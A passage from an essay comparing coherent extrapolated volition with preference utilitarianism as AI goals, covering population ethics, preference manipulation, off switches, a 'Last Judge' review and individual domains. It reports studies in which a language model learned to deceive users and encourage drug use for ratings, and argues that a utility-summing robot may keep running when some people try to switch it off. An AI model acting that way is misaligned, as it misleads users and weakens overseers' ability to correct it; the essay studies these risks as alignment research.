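Mitchell Porter, another commenter, rejected the assumption behind the story. As he understands CEV, the AI should study how human beings make decisions, including ethical ones, and use this to work out how to combine their wishes. A trillion copies of one mind would add almost nothing to such a study. On this reading, CEV isn't vulnerable in the same way, and it isn't preference utilitarianism either, unless the AI finds that human ethics favors adding up wishes. If the AI concludes that each person should have an equal say, it will still have to decide whether Dr Evil counts as one person or a trillion.

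### Is it good to create someone contented?

DanielLC's problem arises partly because total satisfaction rises whenever the AI creates a satisfied person. Many philosophers find it implausible to rank outcomes by this total, even when no AI is involved. Say that 0 marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Ten billion people at a level of 80 have a total of 800 billion, and a trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of 1 trillion. By that ranking, the second outcome is better, even though the lives in it are barely worth living. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

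If the AI adds up satisfied preferences, the new people needn't lead drab lives. The AI could create people whose only wish is for two and two to make four, and they would be perfectly satisfied. The objection here is that their satisfaction is trivial.

Adding up utilities also requires a zero point if the number of people can change. Adding five to all of Fred's utilities changed none of his choices, and with a fixed group any such change shifts every option's total by the same amount. But when options contain different numbers of people, the shift can change their ranking. Ten people at 0.6 have a total of 6, and a hundred people at 0.1 have a total of 10. Subtracting 0.2 from everyone's utility changes the totals to 4 and −10, which reverses the ranking. So a preference utilitarian AI that can create people needs to know which lives are better than nothing, as well as how to compare one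 person's preferences with another's. CEV avoids this problem because its fixed base includes the same people for every option.

Maximising the average instead of the total avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it can still justify replacing people. If the ten die with a satisfaction level of 0 and a thousand contented people follow, the average over everyone who ever lives is about 0.99, which is higher than if the ten were left at 0.6. Maximising the average can also justify creating misery. If 100 people are at a level of 10, adding another 100 at a level of 8 lowers the average to 9, while adding one tortured person at −50 lowers it only to about 9.4, so adding the tortured person counts as better than adding the hundred happy ones.

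The philosopher Christoph Fehige holds that creating a preference and then satisfying it adds nothing, and that only unsatisfied preferences matter. If the AI makes Bob want the lamp post outside his window to be grey, and it's already grey, it's hard to see what good this has done. On Fehige's view, the thousand contented people contribute 0. The ten each fall short of full satisfaction by 0.4, which gives −4 if the AI leaves them alone and −10 if it lets them die, so it no longer has an incentive to replace them.

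But persuading the ten to be content brings the total to 0, so the AI should do that, unless their former wishes still count. Nearly every child will also have some wish that never comes true. On this view, nothing good in the child's own life can make up for that, so having the child is justified only if other people want it enough. A universe in which nobody had ever lived would be at least as good as any other.

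### Four conditions that can't all hold

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that problems like these are unavoidable. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes several of his theorems and applies them to the goals of AI systems. The simplest uses four conditions that most people find reasonable, which a small set of examples shows to be inconsistent:

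1. Some group of very happy people is at least as good as any group, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. Say this happy group is a million people at a level of 100.
2. Making everyone in a group happier, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, doesn't make things worse. So it's no worse to raise the million to 101 and add an enormous crowd at a level of 1.
3. If the badly off group is large enough, perfect equality just above its level is at least as good as the inequality. So it's no worse to put everyone at a level of 2.
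4. If two groups are the same size and everyone in one group is equally well off and happier than everyone in the other, the first group is better. So it's better to put everyone at a level of 3.

By the last three steps, an enormous group at a level of 3 is better than the happy million. But lives at a level of 3 are barely worth living, so the first condition implies that the enormous group isn't better. Maximising the total violates the first condition, and maximising the average violates the second. Fehige's view also violates the second if the added people have any unsatisfied wishes.

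Eckersley argues that an AI can't avoid the problem by learning its goals from people, because its human supervisors have the same conflicting intuitions, or by combining several moral theories. He thinks that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about such rankings. The AI could either leave some comparisons undecided or assign probabilities to different complete rankings. In the first case, at least two of the four comparisons must stay undecided, because settling any three determines the fourth. In the second, every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

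An undecided AI still has to do something, such as wait, ask people, choose at random or investigate further. Eckersley admits that none of these options is ideal. But refusing to decide seems better than confidently replacing the ten.

The same theorem applies to extrapolated people. If Alice's preferences about future populations are complete and consistent, she must have given up one of the theorem's conditions. Bob may have given up a different one. The AI can still maximise the sum of their preferences, because Alice and Bob are a fixed pair even if their preferences concern billions of people who don't exist yet. But the theorem guarantees that the result will conflict with an intuition many people have now. Eckersley also warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could produce a "dictatorship of the present". The farmers face this risk, and CEV avoids it only if the living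 choose to give up some control.

### Bob and the conspiracies

AI systems that influence their users' preferences already exist. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, developed a mathematical model of such influence, in which a person's state of mind, *θ*, can change in response to what the AI does. Write *r*(*a*, *θ*) for how highly someone in state *θ* rates the AI's action *a*. In simplified form, the AI could maximise the ratings people give at each moment,

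*r*(*a*₀, *θ*₀) + *r*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *r*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + …

or judge everything by the person's initial state:

*r*(*a*₀, *θ*₀) + *r*(*a*₁, *θ*₀) + *r*(*a*₂, *θ*₀) + …

These are versions, for a single person, of serving whoever exists at each time and of serving the original ten forever.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at 100. After three rounds the total is

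−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so an AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result: when the changed person would give higher ratings on average, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change. Planning only one step ahead isn't a reliable solution. A recommender system that ignores the future may show clickbait, which gets clicks today and makes users distrust it later.

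Judging everything by Bob's initial state protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him that way and convert him back whenever he begins to doubt. Asking him again every year may not help, since he will say he likes things as they are. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is miserable.

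Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. The most cautious goal allows the AI to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rules out every action.

They classify CEV as a "privileged reward", which means judging everything by one state of mind that the designers regard as correct. This can work well if the designers choose the right state of mind, but that choice requires a moral judgment. Derek's case can still arise, because satisfying the chosen standard may require turning someone into a person who rejects it. An extrapolated Derek would at least know that he was going to hate poetry, though he might want to be a poet anyway.

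Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell people that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use when a user would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with the rest. They were easy to identify because their background descriptions in the simulation implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In most of these tests the model exploited wishes users already had. In one, though, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would do it.

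Real conversations contain some of the same tension. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, lead to value judgments that weren't really the user's own, or result in actions the user's values didn't support. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average, so ratings given at the time tend to count them as successes. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because researchers can rarely see what users do afterwards. Some users did regret sending messages that the AI had written for them, and one said "it wasn't me".

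A friendly AI should let people's preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI which keeps adapting to a user may acquire a hidden incentive to make that user more predictable, and that anchoring people to their current values could prevent the experiences through which values often change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI account for some changes of mind and ignore others, depending on their cause. For instance, it should usually follow someone's later judgments if they are better considered. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI developers regulate how their systems influence people's values over time, and one of their tests is whether people endorse the changes on reflection.

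That test is close to CEV's. Bob's conversion fails it if a better-informed Bob would reject the conspiracy theories. The next generation's wish to clear the forest passes if they would still want this after the same kind of reflection. But the AI has to predict the result of that reflection without influencing it. If it can talk to Bob first, it can easily make its prediction that he would approve come true by persuading him.

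## If the two do coincide, should a designer program preference utilitarianism directly?

A designer who expects extrapolation to end in preference utilitarianism could skip the extrapolation and write the theory into the AI. This is direct specification, whereas CEV is indirect because it gives the AI a way to find out what to value. If only the procedure claim is true, CEV already consists of extrapolating everyone's preferences and maximising their sum, so programming the AI to do that saves no work and removes its ability to replace the procedure later. The shortcut saves more if the endorsement claim is true, because the AI could start with the theory that people would accept after long reflection, without simulating the reflection.

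People in that simulation might suffer, and the AI might change people's minds while trying to predict them. Extrapolation could also fail. When people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wants a young friendly AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. This is a sensible rule, but an AI that has shut down can't help anyone. A faulty simulation could also return the wrong answer even if the right one is preference utilitarianism. A designer who already has that answer seems to have little reason to take these risks.

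### Robots that serve everyone

The fullest case for machines that serve everyone's preferences is *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also worked with Critch on the robot that divides a cake. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sums up the design in three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
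2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell calls Harsanyi's preference utilitarianism "roughly consistent" with the first principle. Like Harsanyi, he thinks people's own wants determine what is good for them. He also thinks AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want.

Russell's slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) show how the other two principles work. Harriet can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A staple is worth 51 cents to Harriet and a paperclip 49 cents, but the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar. Two staples would be worth $1.02 to her, and one of each only $1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more,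 for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, it will infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. So Harriet makes one of each, giving up two cents at first to show the robot what she wants.

In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that nobody he knows in the field expects to put a single universal set of values into a machine. The machine he proposes learns what people value, but its objective of satisfying their preferences is fixed from the start. If the designers also tell it to add those preferences up, that rule is fixed too.

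Programming preference utilitarianism directly could make mistakes harder to correct. Russell's essay cites a result that a robot which is uncertain about a person's preferences never has a reason to stop that person from switching it off, since the attempt suggests that the robot is doing something the person doesn't want. But if a robot serves 100 people and 30 of them try to switch it off, it adds their objections to the total and may well carry on, because it is uncertain about what people want but not about whether the total should decide.

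### Russell's doubts

Russell thinks that several problems need solving first, including the lack of a common scale for comparing different people's preferences. He suspects that people's scales don't usually differ by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad guesses and improve them through observation and neuroscience. He also suggests using time as a common unit, for example by comparing a pinprick with five extra minutes of waiting at an airport. But five minutes may matter more to one traveller than to another.

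He doesn't think we can dismiss utility monsters as imaginary, because humans are utility monsters compared with rats. He also suspects that philosophers are missing some basic axioms for comparing populations of different sizes. This gap could matter soon after people start asking machines for climate policies, since some policies would affect how many people are born. He wants people to work out which moral theories avoid unacceptable consequences before entrusting such decisions to machines.

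Another difficulty is that maximizing the sum of people's utilities can give kinder people less. Suppose Alice cares only about her own well-being, while Bob's utility is his own well-being plus half of Alice's. The sum of their utilities then includes Alice's well-being one and a half times and Bob's once. If each person's well-being is the square root of their share of 100 units of resources, the sum is highest when Alice gets about 69 units and Bob about 31.

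Russell grants that this may seem grossly unfair, but says that Bob would be at peace with it and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself. In this example, however, Bob would welcome a transfer, because an equal split would raise his utility from about 9.7 to 10.6. Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences doesn't help Bob either, because his concern for Alice isn't malicious. The designer has to decide whether that concern should count.

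In Russell's "Somalia problem", Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks her robot for dinner. The robot tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so Russell thinks it needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to how much she paid. But a loyal robot would no longer give everyone's preferences equal weight, as preference utilitarianism requires. The problem is less serious for a single superintelligence that nobody has to buy and that could probably both help people in Somalia and cook dinner.

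### Finding people among the particles

An AI has to identify people before it can add up their preferences. Economists' models usually start with a list of people and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world lists only particles. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tries to define the sum of preferences without assuming such a list of people.

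He uses cellular automata, simple model worlds made of cells. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines the next state of the whole world. A "structure" is any pattern on a finite set of cells. To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld asks which goal would best explain why somebody had chosen it. If *s* is the structure and *u* is a possible utility function, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that *u* is its goal:

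P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) × P(*u*) / P(*s*)

For example, suppose 1,000 patterns could fill a patch of cells, and five of them are equally good at keeping a distant cell lit. Somebody who wanted the cell lit would choose one of those five, so each has a probability of 0.2 given that goal. Somebody who didn't care would choose any of the 1,000, so each has a probability of 0.001. If wanting the cell lit has a prior probability of 0.1 and not caring has 0.9, then for one of the five patterns the probability of wanting the cell lit is

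(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 0.96

If 500 patterns kept the cell lit equally well, the same calculation would give only 0.18. This is why Oesterheld wouldn't normally say that a structure wants to increase entropy (roughly, disorder), which increases almost no matter what the structure does. He also suggests giving simpler goals a higher prior probability.

A structure's welfare is then the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities, and the AI should maximise

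Σ (over times) Σ (over structures) Σ (over utility functions) P(*u* | *s*) × *u*(*h*)

where *h* is the whole history of the world. Structures that don't seem to want anything have a high probability of not caring, so they hardly affect the sum.

The formula doesn't require a definition of "human" or "conscious", but it gives weight to Clippy's automated factory and perhaps to a thermostat. It also counts overlapping structures separately, such as Fred and Fred without one of his toes. Since the sum includes every structure that ever exists, an AI could increase it by creating structures that are easy to satisfy, which is DanielLC's problem again.

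Oesterheld presents his formula as a first step and acknowledges its gaps, so a designer who wants to program preference utilitarianism directly doesn't yet have a program. He sets aside the problem of putting different utility functions on a common scale. The formula's sum may be infinite or depend on the order of the terms. No computer could calculate it even for a simulated world, and in the real world the AI would also need full information about every particle. Trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the result, which is hard to check because nobody can compute it.

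### Learning values instead of writing them down

Bill Hibbard, a retired scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks machines should learn human values. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a discussion with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, he compares values to language. Linguists spent generations writing grammar rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real language did better. Hibbard expects any written summary of human values to be inaccurate too.

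His design has two stages. The second agent starts acting in the world only after the first has learned a model of each human's preferences, as he explains in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, which compares the design with Russell's. In his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he derives a utility function from each model and averages these functions over all humans. With a fixed population, averaging ranks outcomes in the same order as summing, so this is close to preference utilitarianism.

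Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence could learn what people value, but he asked how to make it care. The instruction "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" also contains words that nobody can define precisely, and he said that he couldn't explain what he meant by them in conversation, let alone in code. It is unclear whether "human" includes infants and uploads, whether "values" are something encoded in the brain's reward system or what a person would want after reflection, and how the machine should combine different people's values.

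Hibbard replied that many answers might be good enough. Almost every reasonable person thinks human extinction is about the worst thing that could happen, so an AI that combined people's values in any adequate way would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that some people would accept painless extinction to end suffering. If the AI adds up preferences, a few such people probably won't change the result. But Muehlhauser also pointed out that humanity survives in many terrible futures, such as one where the AI lobotomises everybody.

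Hibbard wanted to exclude some of the values the machine learned. Some people want to destroy or subjugate other groups, and he suggested removing such wishes from the learned values by "semantic surgery", leaving the people themselves unchanged. This resembles Harsanyi's exclusion, and somebody has to decide what to cut. Hibbard worried even more that a small group would build an AI to serve only themselves, which even a perfect method of learning values wouldn't prevent.

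### Stuck with a definition

Yudkowsky objects to direct specification, arguing that a short list of principles leaves out most of what people value and that a superintelligence might enforce the list forever. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* also concludes, from thought experiments and psychological evidence, that human values are complex and hard to specify. Muehlhauser illustrates the danger with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a utility function, which it will then enforce precisely until the end of time. If the function is hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, all repeating the same intense pleasure.

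Preference utilitarianism is less vulnerable to this objection than most theories. If people value novelty, friendship and clean rivers, their preferences already include these things, so the designer doesn't have to list them. But summing preferences means treating even a belief in absolute rights as just one more preference. If the endorsement claim is true, people would accept that after reflection, but the designer's definition of "preference" could still be wrong.

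In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that many old objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety, such as choosing the wrong objective or causing harmful side effects. She compares reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal, with hedonistic utilitarianism. The comparison is loose, because the system maximises its own reward while a utilitarian cares about everybody's happiness. But both can go badly wrong if the definition of what to maximise leaves something out.

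The worry about being unable to reverse the choice applies to any theory. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page that sets out Yudkowsky's view, describes a hypothetical in which the ancient Greeks program a superintelligence to promote their virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Greek preference utilitarians would have done better, since the AI could have followed people's preferences as they changed. But they might have left out slaves' preferences, and nobody could have added them later.

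Modern designers change their minds too. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building superintelligent machines to recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky warned in his 2004 essay that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and he defended his criticism of Hibbard's idea in a 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*. By 2012 Hibbard was saying that hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't describe human values accurately, and that no written summary would. If somebody had successfully built the machine he proposed in 2001, his later views would have come too late. Singer's move to hedonistic utilitarianism would also have come too late for a designer who had already programmed his earlier preference utilitarianism.

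### The work that comes back

A direct design also saves less work than it seems to. If the AI follows informed preferences, as Harsanyi recommends, it has to work out which drug Ron would want for his pneumonia if he knew the facts. It has to do the same for everyone else and for every question, including questions about the distant future that most people have never considered. This is most of what extrapolation means in CEV. The AI could avoid this work by using people's actual preferences, but then it would give Ron the wrong drug.

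The designer must also choose a common scale for preferences and decide whose preferences count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further problems for approaches that define values by preferences, including antisocial preferences, changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring what people want from what they do. A designer who programs preference utilitarianism directly must settle all of these questions before the AI starts. CEV could leave some of them to the extrapolated people, although its designers would still have to choose the first extrapolation base.

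So even if people would accept preference utilitarianism on reflection, they might choose a different version from the designer's. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they would accept the theory. Suppose also that the designer has an 80 per cent chance of matching their choice on each of three questions: how far to idealise preferences, which scale to use and whom to count. If these chances are independent, the probability that the designer's code matches what people would choose is

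0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

### How sure should a designer be?

Let *p* be the probability that extrapolation would lead to the same version of preference utilitarianism that the designer would program. If it would, extrapolating is unnecessary and causes a loss of *c*. If it wouldn't, programming the theory directly causes a net loss of *g*, after subtracting whatever loss extrapolation would have caused. Both losses are on a scale where 1 is the difference between an excellent future and a worthless one.

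| | Same result (probability *p*) | Different result (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate first | lose *c* | lose 0 |
| Program the theory directly | lose 0 | lose *g* |

Direct programming has the lower expected loss only if

*pc* > (1 − *p*)*g*

which means that *p* must be greater than *g* / (*c* + *g*). If *c* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The 46 per cent in the previous example is far below this.

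These numbers are only illustrations, and the threshold changes a lot with them:

| *c* | *g* | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |

The expected loss from extrapolating, *c*, rises if a careless rival is about to launch another AI, or if the simulation might create suffering minds or return a wrong answer. A one in five chance of losing half the value of the future would make *c* 0.1. But *c* falls if the direct design has to do most of the extrapolation anyway, because *c* counts only the additional loss. In that case, the first row of the table may be closer to the truth than the second.

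The loss from a mistaken direct design, *g*, is largest if nobody can correct the AI. It is smaller if what people would have chosen differs only slightly from preference utilitarianism. It may also be smaller if the AI counts people's preferences about its own rule, because it would then replace that rule if enough people objected strongly enough.

### Two designers

The calculation applies to a designer who believes only that humanity would accept preference utilitarianism. She wants the AI to do what people would want on reflection, so if they would choose something else, she has failed by her own standard. Her confidence should depend on the evidence that people would accept it, and that evidence doesn't come close to supporting a probability of 0.83. Even if her prediction is right, people may resent that she decided for them.

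A designer who already accepts preference utilitarianism has different reasons. If extrapolated people would reject the theory, she thinks they would be choosing a worse future, so extrapolating is what costs her something. Tomasik had a similar reason for advising people who shared his values to promote them directly. The main risk for her is that her theory or her code is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that both are right. Suppose that extrapolating would cost her 0.3 if they are right, because people might choose something else, and that direct programming would cost 0.5 if either is wrong. She should program the theory directly only if *q* is greater than

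0.5 / (0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.63

If she is 80 per cent sure of the theory and 70 per cent sure of the code assuming the theory is right, *q* is 0.56 and she should extrapolate.

Her theory also gives her reasons to consult people. Their wish to have a say is itself a preference, and if many of them would hate living under an AI whose values she chose alone, extrapolating might satisfy more preferences overall. She can treat preference utilitarianism as the standard for a good outcome without making the AI calculate totals. Roff doubts that utilitarians can separate the standard from the method of decision, but a designer does something like that whenever she picks the AI she expects to have the best results.

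If *q* is high enough, she will still program preference utilitarianism directly. But people with other theories can be just as confident and do the same calculation, which is why Yudkowsky asked what rule we would want al-Qaeda programmers to follow.

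## What could a designer build to avoid the difficulties?

A designer may doubt preference utilitarianism too much to program it directly, but also not trust CEV with the whole future. The smallest change would be to keep CEV but have someone review its answer before the AI acts on it. A designer could also limit what the AI may decide for people, give it a mixture of goals, aim it at something other than preferences, or build a less ambitious AI first.

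### One person with an off switch

In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer 1 to let the AI go ahead or 0 to stop it. In his later account, he imagines the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the judge said no.

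The judge can't ask for changes, because Yudkowsky accepts off switches but not "steering wheels". Programmers who could adjust the outcome would be deciding humanity's future themselves. He measures their influence in bits, counting a choice among *n* designs as log₂ *n* bits. He would allow about three attempts at an initial dynamic (1.6 bits) but would be very reluctant to allow sixteen (4 bits). If CEV failed, the next attempt might extrapolate an idealised typical human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

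A judge would catch an obviously terrible result, whether it came from a bug or from what people really want. But the judge might also reject a good one. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thinks any good future is guaranteed to contain something that horrifies us. In one of his cases, extrapolated humanity lets infants develop into whatever their own minds would become, which may not be human adults. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the wise-sounding philosophical reasons, and has to decide whether this is moral progress or a disaster. A simulated future might also contain things that harm the mind of anyone who sees them.

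The check gets weaker each time the designers try again. Yudkowsky warns that if a project needed a dozen attempts, the design that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose each new design has a 10 per cent chance of being good, a 20 per cent chance of a hidden flaw and a 70 per cent chance of a flaw that the judge notices. With one attempt, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent, and the most likely result is a safe stop. If the designers keep trying until something passes, the chance of a disaster is

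0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

An off switch also gives no reason to prefer CEV to preference utilitarianism, since designers could attach one to either.

### A vote by the people who built it

Yudkowsky designed a more elaborate check for the selfish majority, whose extrapolated wishes would let them own and hurt artificial people. It works in stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth, as in ordinary CEV.
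2. It separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. They can approve or reject everyone's CEV but can't amend it.
3. If they approve, the AI carries it out. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of the result that comes from people who, given unchecked power, would ignore other people's wishes and welfare.
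4. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely.

The contributors might reject a tolerable result because they expected to like the fallback better. Yudkowsky would therefore have the AI remove such strategic thoughts from their extrapolation, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow. For a similar reason, the AI should extrapolate everyone else as though nobody were going to check the result.

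He describes the fallback as poetic justice. If it's acceptable for powerful people to ignore everyone else, the selfish can't complain when the contributors ignore them. The filter is also broader than Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences, because it covers people who are merely indifferent to the minds inside their computers.

This gives the builders a privilege, which CEV was supposed to avoid. The privilege is small, because their votes can lead to only three results (everyone's CEV, the fallback or a shutdown), and a choice among three is again about 1.6 bits. A more serious weakness is that the AI extrapolates the contributors with the same method as everybody else. If a bug made extrapolated people crueller than the real ones, it would affect the contributors too, and they might approve the result. The bug wouldn't affect the Last Judge's verdict, because the Last Judge is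 an actual person.

The staged check also weakens Yudkowsky's worry that including animals might be a permanent mistake, because the contributors could reject a version that included them and the AI would then use only humans' values. Yudkowsky raises this possibility himself, and then relies on his political argument for leaving animals out.

### A domain for each person

Checks apply after the AI has combined people's wishes. A designer could instead exclude some matters from that combination by giving each person control of a domain made up of their body, their home and perhaps a region of space. The AI would follow that person's extrapolated wishes there, and no majority could vote to take the domain away. Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the initial dynamic, but individual domains don't need such a list.

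However, domains can leave everybody worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob each own a house that could be red or blue. Each prefers their own house to be red, with a strength of 1, and the other's to be blue, with a strength of 3. If each decides about their own house, both houses are red and each person gets 1, whereas two blue houses would give each of them 3. By letting them decide this way, the AI would go against a unanimous preference, so by Harsanyi's theorem it wouldn't be maximising any weighted sum. Alice and Bob could solve this with a contract. A contract is less likely to help Chris and Dorothy, because each of them cares about every domino tower in the universe, including those in the other's half.

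Domains don't protect minds that somebody creates inside his own domain. The selfish majority's rule, that people may do anything they like with their own computers, is a system of domains. The outcome then depends on which beings get a domain.

Yudkowsky objects that a designer who starts with domains has to answer that question, and decide how domains interact, correctly on the first try, because no domain's owner could rewrite the rules for all of them. If the AI starts with a collective procedure, humanity can decide later to divide the world into domains, or to extend citizenship to chimpanzees, but a world that starts with domains can't switch to a collective procedure. He says that if only the switch from domains to a collective procedure were possible, he would advocate starting with domains. He also admits that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a system that allows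 coercion at all.

People with domains could agree to pool them, but getting everyone to agree would be hard. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all eight billion would agree is *e*⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. The rest could still pool their domains without the people who refused, which might be good enough. A mistake about who has a domain is harder to correct. If the original rules gave chimpanzees none, or left infants to grow into something their parents never intended, no voluntary agreement among the owners would change the rules themselves.

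But in this argument Yudkowsky considers only what humanity can do as a whole. Someone in a persecuted minority can't turn the collective procedure into an individual one, because only the majority she needs protection from can do that. Christian Rovner, the reader who pressed Yudkowsky about rights, made a similar point. When Yudkowsky asked whether he wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him, Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves."

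Cederborg's proposal falls between a collective procedure and separate domains. The initial dynamic would give each person a meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. In the simplest version, she would have a veto. A fanatic's wish to see her in hell would then never enter the bargaining, however strong it was or however many people shared it. This would protect her without a separate territory, and people could still decide other matters together.

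It is hard to say which preferences refer to whom. When Alice and Bob both need the last dose of a drug, the neighbours' wish that Bob get it refers only to Bob, but Alice will die if it comes true. A veto would also let a violent man block everyone's wish to restrain him. A weaker protection than a veto would require the designer to decide how much influence each person has, and enough fanatics might still overcome it. Like domains, the proposal protects only the individuals it counts.

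### Mixing preferences with happiness

A designer who isn't sure what to maximise could maximise a mixture. In *Very different, very adequate outcomes*, Stuart Armstrong combines a utility function *U*ₚ for a person's preferences with another, *U*ₕ, for the person's pleasure:

*U* = *qU*ₚ + (1 − *q*)*U*ₕ

At *q* = 0 the AI cares only about pleasure, and people no longer matter as agents. At *q* = 1 it cares only about preferences, naively treating whatever people choose as fine. Such an AI might leave some people with depression miserable forever because they are unwilling to change. Armstrong claims that setting *q* anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent would lead to enormously different outcomes, but none would be a disaster. Few people would risk the survival of the universe to adjust *q* within that range.

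Whether he is right depends on how good a compromise is available. Suppose the AI has three options:

| Option | *U*ₚ | *U*ₕ |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss that nobody chose | 0 | 1 |
| Everything people chose, in misery | 1 | 0 |
| A compromise | *m* | *m* |

The compromise scores *m*, the bliss scores 1 − *q* and the misery scores *q*, so the compromise wins only if *m* is greater than both *q* and 1 − *q*. For it to win at every *q* from 5 to 95 per cent, *m* must be more than 0.95. If the best compromise scores only 0.8 on each scale, the AI chooses it when *q* is between 20 and 80 per cent, but at 5 per cent the AI chooses the bliss, which nobody wanted.

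Wei Dai made much the same objection, asking why, if a *q* near 0 is a disaster, 5 per cent isn't near enough to be one. If preferences are all that matters, and lowering *q* from 100 to 5 per cent halves their satisfaction, that would be as bad as a 50 per cent risk of extinction, which is hard to call adequate. Armstrong replied that no value of *q* is the true one, because human preferences are contradictory and underdefined. People mind losing something they value more than they enjoy gaining it, so he thinks every important preference should have some influence on the future. He suggested that a smoothed version of the minimum might work better than a weighted average. A plain minimum would score the bliss and the misery 0 each, so the AI would choose the compromise even if *m* were 0.8.

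The mixture also needs a common scale, although here it is a scale for two goals within one person. Armstrong thinks a rough scale will do as long as the results aren't crazy, but a commenter showed how a reasonable-looking one could fail. People can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. If the worst torture is −100, mild misery −1 and great happiness 10, stretching the scale from 0 to 1 puts mild misery at

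(−1 + 100) / 110 = 0.9

Moving someone from mild misery to great happiness then adds only 0.1 to *U*ₕ. An AI that gave equal weight to pleasure and preferences might leave everybody slightly unhappy forever.

Another commenter thought the extra term was unnecessary because pleasure is one of the things people want. A preference utilitarian like Harsanyi should agree. If *U*ₚ stands for what a well-informed person would want, rather than what people actually choose, the depressed person's informed preferences probably include feeling better. The pleasure term then protects against extrapolating preferences badly, but makes the outcome slightly worse if the extrapolation works.

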